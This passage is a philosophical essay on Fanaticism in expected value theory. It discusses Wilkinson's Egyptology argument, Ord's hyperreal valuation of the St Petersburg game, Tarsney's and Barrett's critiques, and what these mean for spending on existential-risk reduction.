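Russell concludes that "All of the consistent views that emerge are very strange." In the 2021 draft, Russell adds that it is premature to be confident in any of them. Totalism combined with expected value theory had seemed attractive because it was tidy, but it loses much of that tidiness once lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes. Someone who rejects Fanaticism can keep the reflection principles. This weakens Wilkinson's case, because he defends Fanaticism by comparing its drawbacks with those of rejecting it.

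### Wilkinson's narrower principle

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts that unrestricted Separability is false and looks for a weaker version. He thinks a version limited to finitely many outcomes is too weak, because it would allow our choices today to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game. It wouldn't apply even if we knew that the total value of events in ancient Egypt was between 0 and 1,000, since there are infinitely many possible values in that range.

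He proposes that Separability should hold whenever the background is probabilistically independent of both lotteries, meaning that you would learn nothing about the background from how either lottery turned out. What happened in Egypt is usually independent of what your donation achieves.

The restriction blocks the proof with H and T, because H is not independent of itself. If the background is instead a copy of H with its own coin and game, adding it to H gives the same totals with the same probabilities as adding it to T, so there is no conflict. The restriction also blocks the argument with the distant galaxy, because the galaxy's population depends on whether X succeeds.

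But the Egyptology argument still works. In the earlier example, the 10 percent chance of 100 dominates the certain 1 once we add the independent background, so by the new principle the gamble must also be better without the background. With wider backgrounds and larger prizes, the same reasoning applies to any probability above zero, which establishes Fanaticism.

Wilkinson knows of no contradiction between Stochastic Dominance, Fanaticism and the new principle, and a simple ranking rule shows that they are compatible. The rule ranks A above B whenever adding some independent background to both would make A stochastically dominate B. This rule satisfies all three principles. It would be inconsistent only if one background made A dominate B and another made B dominate A. But then adding both backgrounds at once would make each lottery dominate the other, which is impossible.

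This doesn't answer Russell's question of why anyone should accept the narrow principle but not the broad one. Wilkinson first considers a full sure-thing principle, which adds a clause for strict preference to Positive Reflection. Together with Background Independence, it would support the narrow principle. But he has to reject the sure-thing principle because the two independent games show that it conflicts with Fanaticism.

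He replaces it with the Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle, which applies only when, whatever you learn, you are still comparing the same two lotteries with a constant added to all their values. This covers learning the value of events in Egypt, but not learning Y's outcome, because you then compare X with 512 after one result and with 16 after another. Wilkinson reasons that only differences in value matter when we compare lotteries, so a constant shift doesn't change the choice.

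This is a good answer to Russell's question, because its reason applies to independent backgrounds but not to H and T. It also recovers part of the Indology argument, since discoveries about the Indus Valley would likewise only shift the values.

However, the shifted principle lets us infer a ranking with the background added from a ranking of the two lotteries on their own, and the Egyptology argument requires the reverse inference. That inference works if the two lotteries are comparable. If the gamble were not better on its own, the safe option would be at least as good, and it would remain so with the background added, contrary to Stochastic Dominance. But someone who thinks the two are incomparable can accept the shifted principle and reject Fanaticism. One such view is Tarsney's, on which Stochastic Dominance is the only principle for ranking lotteries.

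### Correlation and risk

Under the narrow principle, some comparisons also still depend on distant events. T + H is better than H + H, although H and T are equally good. Correlated backgrounds arise outside coin games too. In Dyson's Wager, a universe that allows your research to succeed would presumably also allow other civilisations to run positronium minds. The value of distant galaxies is then not independent of the gamble, so we can't use the principle to justify ignoring them.

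Wilkinson considers defending this exception by appealing to risk, but gives up the defence because his own premises rule out almost all caution. The defence is that a cautious person could reasonably treat doubling a bet differently from hedging it. Suppose H pays 1 if a coin lands heads and T pays 1 if it lands tails. Then H + H is an even chance of 2 or nothing, while T + H pays 1 for certain.

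This is because the Egyptology argument also applies to many cases that don't involve tiny probabilities. Whenever one lottery has a greater expected value than another, adding some independent background uncertainty to both makes the first stochastically dominate the second. The narrow principle and Stochastic Dominance therefore imply nearly every ranking that expected value theory does, apart from some ties.

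The person who uses square roots prefers saving one life for certain to an even chance of saving three. A Laplace background with a scale of only 2.1 lives makes the gamble dominate the certain option. The narrow principle then requires this person to prefer the gamble even without the background. Anyone with this ordinary risk aversion therefore has to reject the principle, whatever they think about one-in-a-million chances.

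Risk-averse people who accept Fanaticism must therefore let unaffected events matter too, so this drawback is not specific to rejecting Fanaticism. Wilkinson could answer that the Egyptology argument also discredits risk aversion about moral value. But the 2022 article was meant to defend Fanaticism using premises much weaker than expected value theory, and these premises come close to implying the whole theory.

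### Giving the games infinite values

Another approach is to keep value unbounded but distinguish between infinite expected values. Expected value theory ordinarily assigns the same value, +∞, to the St Petersburg game, to a half chance of playing it, and to a version with doubled prizes. Ord (2025) gives them different infinite values in *Evaluating the Infinite* and argues that this undermines a common reason for adopting bounded utility.

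Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. The value of an infinite sum depends on the sequence of its running totals. For example, 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the running totals 1, 2, 3 and so on, which represent an infinite number called ω. For the St Petersburg game, he adds each prize's contribution to the expected value, starting with the smallest prize. The running total up to a prize of N is log₂ N, rounded down, so the game is worth log₂ ω, rounded down. This is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω, and a 50% chance of playing the game is worth half as much.

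This method makes T + H worth exactly 1 more than H + H in the coin lotteries, as Stochastic Dominance requires. But H and T have equal values, so Separability still fails. Ord notes that adding the contributions toss by toss makes the game worth ω instead. H + H and T + H are then both worth ω, which fits Separability but violates Stochastic Dominance, so the new numbers don't remove the need to choose between the two principles.

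Adding by size of prize also has its own problem. Suppose we increase every prize in the game by 1, which should make it better. The running total for the improved game is usually higher, but it is slightly lower whenever N is a power of two, because the original prize of N already counts and the improved prize of N + 1 does not. Which game has the higher value then depends on the ultrafilter, an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals that determines which positions in the sequences count. Ord lists this kind of dependence as a limitation of his method and treats claims that vary with the choice of ultrafilter as indeterminate.

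Ord's proposal also conflicts with the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. According to this axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a small enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is worse than B. Let A be a prize worth ω, B the St Petersburg game and C nothing. On Ord's numbers, any ordinary positive chance of A is better than B. He suggests either giving up the axiom or allowing infinitely small probabilities, and considers both reasonable. This is hardly a new problem for people who maximise unbounded expected value, since they already rank any chance of playing the St Petersburg game above saving one life for certain.

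Ord's numbers don't help with Russell's two independent games. Whatever Y pays is finite, and the unplayed X still has infinite expected value, so a fanatic who chose Y will wish they had kept X.

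## Fanaticism and the case for reducing existential risk

Although nobody is likely to offer you a St Petersburg game, donors and governments do choose between near-certain benefits and small reductions in existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or suffers some comparably permanent disaster. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) quotes Nick Bostrom's 2013 calculation about such choices as an example of reasoning that many people will find fanatical.

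Bostrom estimates that a civilisation spread across the stars could support the equivalent of at least 10^52 human lives in digital form. He gives this figure only a 1 percent chance of being right and considers cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". The arithmetic is:

- Expected future lives: 10^52 × 10^−2 = 10^50.
- Cut in risk: 10^−9 × 10^−9 × 10^−2 = 10^−20.
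- Expected lives gained: 10^50 × 10^−20 = 10^30.

Bostrom himself gives a lower figure, saying the cut is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10^11 × 10^9 = 10^20 lives. This understates his result by a factor of ten billion, but the error does not affect his argument. On either figure, someone who maximises expected value should let a billion people die to secure a cut in risk that will almost certainly make no difference.

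### How Wilkinson's article entered the debate

Wilkinson says that his article "first took shape" at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, where researchers study such choices. He spent several months there in late 2019 and early 2020 and ran a reading group on fanaticism. He introduced an early draft on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post called *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*. In that draft, Fanaticism was a claim about which lottery we are rationally required to choose, whereas the published thesis is only about which lottery is better. The draft also contained an argument, which he later dropped, based on the assumption that we can put at least some value on every lottery. The working paper, number 4-2020 in the institute's series, came out in September 2020, and the journal version followed in January 2022.

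Harris writes in the institute's summary that lobbying governments to cut their nuclear arsenals has only a tiny chance of preventing the worst nuclear wars, but that Wilkinson's arguments strengthen the case for it if the potential benefits are large enough. On the forum, one reader asked whether Wilkinson would really hand his wallet to a Pascal's mugger.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill do not mention Wilkinson in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), either in their discussion of fanaticism or in their references. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, however, they cite him in defence of strong longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our most important decisions matter most. Elliott Thornley added the citation when summarising their paper for the institute.

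Greaves and MacAskill do use the same kind of argument. They call fanaticism "one of the most plausible ways" in which their case might fail, and they reply that avoiding it may have consequences that are too hard to accept. They base this reply on Beckstead and Thomas's sequence of gambles, described earlier, and present it as tentative because research on non-fanatical theories was still "embryonic".

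### How small the chances are

They also reply that the probabilities may not be small enough for fanaticism to matter. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence.

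The estimates of near-term extinction risk that Greaves and MacAskill cite range from about 1 percent to 50 percent. On those figures the danger is far from remote, so the probability of the catastrophes themselves is not low enough to make spending on preventing them fanatical.

Alternatively, the complaint might be that a single donor can hardly change the risk, which is true. Greaves and MacAskill imagine that $10 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 and that a donor gives $10,000 of it. They put the donor's share of the reduction at one in ten billion, but the correct figure is one in a hundred billion, since the donor supplies a millionth of the money. They concede that we rarely act on probabilities this small in ordinary life.

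Neither point shows that the work is worthwhile only if Fanaticism is true. To test this, we can calculate how many future lives must be at stake for the spending to match bednets in expected value. Thornley gives Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for pandemics and asteroids, and a rate of 0.025 lives saved per $100 for the best near-term charities. If that rate held at any scale, $1 billion would save 250,000 lives. Spending the same amount for a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe would match this in expected value if 25 billion lives were at stake.

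| Spending | Estimated cut in risk | Lives needed to match bednets | Years to reach that number, at ten billion lives a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion on AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | 25 billion | 250 |
| $250 billion on pandemic prevention | 1 in 2.2 million | 140 trillion | 1.4 million |
| $1.2 billion on asteroid detection | 1 in 300 billion | 90 quadrillion | 900 million |

The case for the AI spending doesn't depend on an astronomical payoff. Someone who rejects Fanaticism and expects humanity to last only a few more centuries could still favour the spending, provided they accept the estimate of 1 in 100,000. The case for asteroid detection, by contrast, depends on almost a billion years of human history. Its chance of success is also far below the one-in-a-million chances that Greaves and MacAskill use as their everyday comparison, even though a whole society would be paying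 for it.

Much therefore depends on the estimates, and Greaves and MacAskill admit there is little objective evidence for them. If $1 billion spent on AI safety lowered the risk by only one in ten billion, there would have to be 2.5 quadrillion future lives for the spending to match bednets. They consider an estimated risk reduction that small unreasonable, but say the issue is contentious.

Fanaticism is not enough to justify this spending either. As another reader on the forum pointed out, Wilkinson's arguments show that some prize is large enough, but longtermists need the prizes actually available to be large enough. For example, someone who scores saving n lives as log₁₀(1 + n) accepts Fanaticism, because the score has no ceiling. Saving one life for certain scores about 0.3. Bostrom's gamble, a 10^−22 chance of saving 10^52 lives once we include his 1 percent, has an expected score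 of about 5 × 10^−21, so this person would save the one life. Wilkinson's later argument would rule out such a scale, but Fanaticism alone does not.

Fanaticism might even draw money away from existential risk. Barrett (2024) objects in *In Defence of Moderation* that fanatics would have to spend their time looking for slight differences in the chance of infinite value, since any such chance would outweigh every finite benefit. Tarsney and Wilkinson also note in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that if the future contains infinite value, many of the theories behind longtermism seem to imply that no available action is better than any other.

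### Small probabilities and small changes in probability

Tarsney compares reducing existential risk to voting. Suppose you can either vote or spend an hour watching television. Your candidate already has a substantial chance of winning, and your vote makes that chance slightly higher, rather than turning certain defeat into a tiny chance of winning. If you stay home, the chance doesn't change, and you get an hour of television whoever wins. Similarly, humanity has a real chance of surviving and a real chance of not surviving, and a donor slightly raises the chance that it survives.

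These two choices illustrate the difference, using Tarsney's structure and a scale of one in a million:

| | Sure gain | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| A lone tiny chance | 1 for certain | 1,000,000 with probability 0.000002, otherwise 0 |
| A small shift | 1,000,001 with probability 0.499999, otherwise 1 | 1,000,000 with probability 0.500001, otherwise 0 |

The gamble's expected value is higher by 1 in both rows. But in the second row every outcome has a probability of about one half, and only the difference between the probabilities is tiny. Tarsney thinks we describe voting and existential risk in terms of tiny probabilities because we focus on the difference we make, when we should care about how things turn out.

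He thinks anyone who finds the first gamble fanatical will feel the same about the second, so small shifts are still open to suspicion. A theory meant to stop fanatical reasoning in practice therefore has to deal with both, but the usual theories deal only with the first.

One of these is tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst outcomes of each lottery, up to a small probability such as 0.01 percent at each end. It removes the prize from the gamble in the first row. In the second row the large prize is about as likely as not, so tail discounting keeps it and gives the same ranking as expected value theory. Likewise, if the risk of extinction is one half, tail discounting counts even a minute reduction in that risk in full.

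The starting probability need not be that high. In Barrett's example, a charity saves 1,000 lives for certain, while a research project has a 10^−18 chance of producing 10^27 lives. Tail discounting favours the charity. But suppose there is also a separate 1 percent chance that 10^27 lives will exist whatever you do. That chance is too large to ignore, so tail discounting now favours the research, which raises it by 10^−18.

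Bounded utility fails for a different reason. Suppose a world where humanity dies out early scores 0.1 and a world with a vast future scores almost 1. A health programme would add 0.000001 to the first score and almost nothing to the second, which is already close to the ceiling. If the risk of early extinction is 1 in 1,000, the programme adds about one billionth to the expected score. Cutting the risk by two in a billion is better, because it adds 1.8 billionths. The safer humanity is to begin with, the less the programme adds to the expected score, because it would probably benefit a world that is already near the ceiling.

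Barrett agrees that neither theory captures our intuitions, but still rejects Fanaticism. He is most attracted to the view that we should ignore tiny chances of making an enormous difference to what would otherwise have happened. On this view, the charity takes priority over the research whether or not the 10^27 lives might exist anyway.

However, this proposal can treat the same benefit differently depending on whether a group or a single funder pays for it. Suppose it ignores any chance below one in a million. A million donors giving $10,000 each could together fund the $10 billion programme and lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. Under Barrett's rule, each donor would disregard that benefit, but a government funding the whole programme would count it in full.

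In a footnote, Tarsney raises a possibility that creates a further problem for Barrett's rule. If history is very sensitive to small changes, every choice may have a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe and an almost equal chance of causing one. Suppose your donation has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a very slightly higher chance of preventing one. Neither chance is small enough to ignore, so the rule would count both, and the tiny difference between them could again determine whether you should donate.

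### A general ban goes in a circle

Tarsney shows that a complete ban on fanatical trades has a serious cost. The ban requires that there be some sure improvement and some small probability p such that we always prefer the improvement to moving a probability of p or less from any outcome to any better one. He proves that this conflicts with three assumptions:

- Acyclicity: if each lottery in a sequence is better than the one before, the first is not better than the last.
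- Minimal dominance: if one outcome is better than another, getting it for certain is better than getting the other for certain.
- No limits: any outcome could be better, and any outcome could be worse.

Bounded utility can satisfy all three.

A small version of the proof uses three equally likely states of the world. Let the sure improvement be 1, and suppose the ban covers shifts of probability up to one third. (A realistic ban would cover only much smaller shifts.)

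| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A and B each improve on a lottery that pays 0, 4 and 4. A raises the payoff from 0 to 4 in one state, which has a probability of one third, whereas B adds 1 in every state. The ban therefore ranks B above A, and for the same reason it ranks C above B and D above C. But A pays 4 for certain and D pays only 3, so A is better than D and the preferences form a cycle.

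With a threshold of one in a million, the same construction takes a million steps. Tarsney grants that the problem is less serious when the cycle is longer. Someone who ignores only differences below 10^−15 need not have any cycle shorter than 10^15 steps, and would be hard to exploit. Tarsney still considers acyclicity too plausible to give up.

The proof also implies that bounded utility and tail discounting cannot rule out all fanatical reasoning, because both avoid cycles. Tarsney constructs a theory that does rule it all out, by comparing lotteries percentile by percentile and disregarding an advantage that appears in only a tiny range of percentiles. As the proof implies, this theory produces cycles.

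None of this establishes Fanaticism. If we strengthen acyclicity to transitivity and assume that every pair of lotteries has a ranking, for some starting lottery some tiny shift in probability must be at least as good as the sure improvement. A person with bounded utility can accept that and still reject Fanaticism. Tarsney doubts that every pair has a ranking. He recommends that people who dislike Fanaticism adopt a middle view, on which a safe option and a long shot may have no ranking, so choosing either is permissible.

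He also explains how someone with this view can avoid going in a circle. They begin with no preferences among the four lotteries except A over D, and treat each choice as binding on later ones. They may swap A for B and B for C, but they must then refuse D, because they have committed themselves to C being at least as good as A, which is better than D.

This prevents a certain loss, but not a nearly certain one. In the million-step version, a person can start with 1,000,001 for certain and stop one step before the end. They then hold a lottery that pays 999,999 unless a one-in-a-million event occurs, in which case it pays 2,000,000. They accept a nearly certain loss for a tiny chance of a gain, which is what opponents of Fanaticism hoped to avoid. Tarsney allows that this may be unreasonable but does not think it obviously irrational.

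### Gambles that background uncertainty may settle

If Tarsney is right that uncertainty about inhabited planets already settles many gambles with odds of 1 in 10^9 or better, the middle view may leave less freedom than it seems to. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) sets out the reasoning, which starts from the idea that the total value of distant events roughly tracks the number of such planets. Astronomers estimate that number with the Drake equation, which multiplies several very uncertain factors, and the resulting uncertainty is spread widely enough for Tarsney's theorem on background value to apply. Even someone who doubts this particular distribution should give some weight to others like it, and averaging over all the candidates produces a distribution with the necessary spread.

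If this is right, opponents of Fanaticism may have to accept the first two kinds of spending in the table above (1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2.2 million) when the stakes are large enough. Asteroid detection and the single $10,000 donation fall below 1 in 10^9, and Bostrom's 10^−20 reduction in risk is far below that.

The argument also requires the background to be independent of the gamble, which is doubtful in the case of existential risk. If advanced technology tends to destroy the civilisations that develop it, that tendency affects both humanity's chances of survival and the number of flourishing planets elsewhere.
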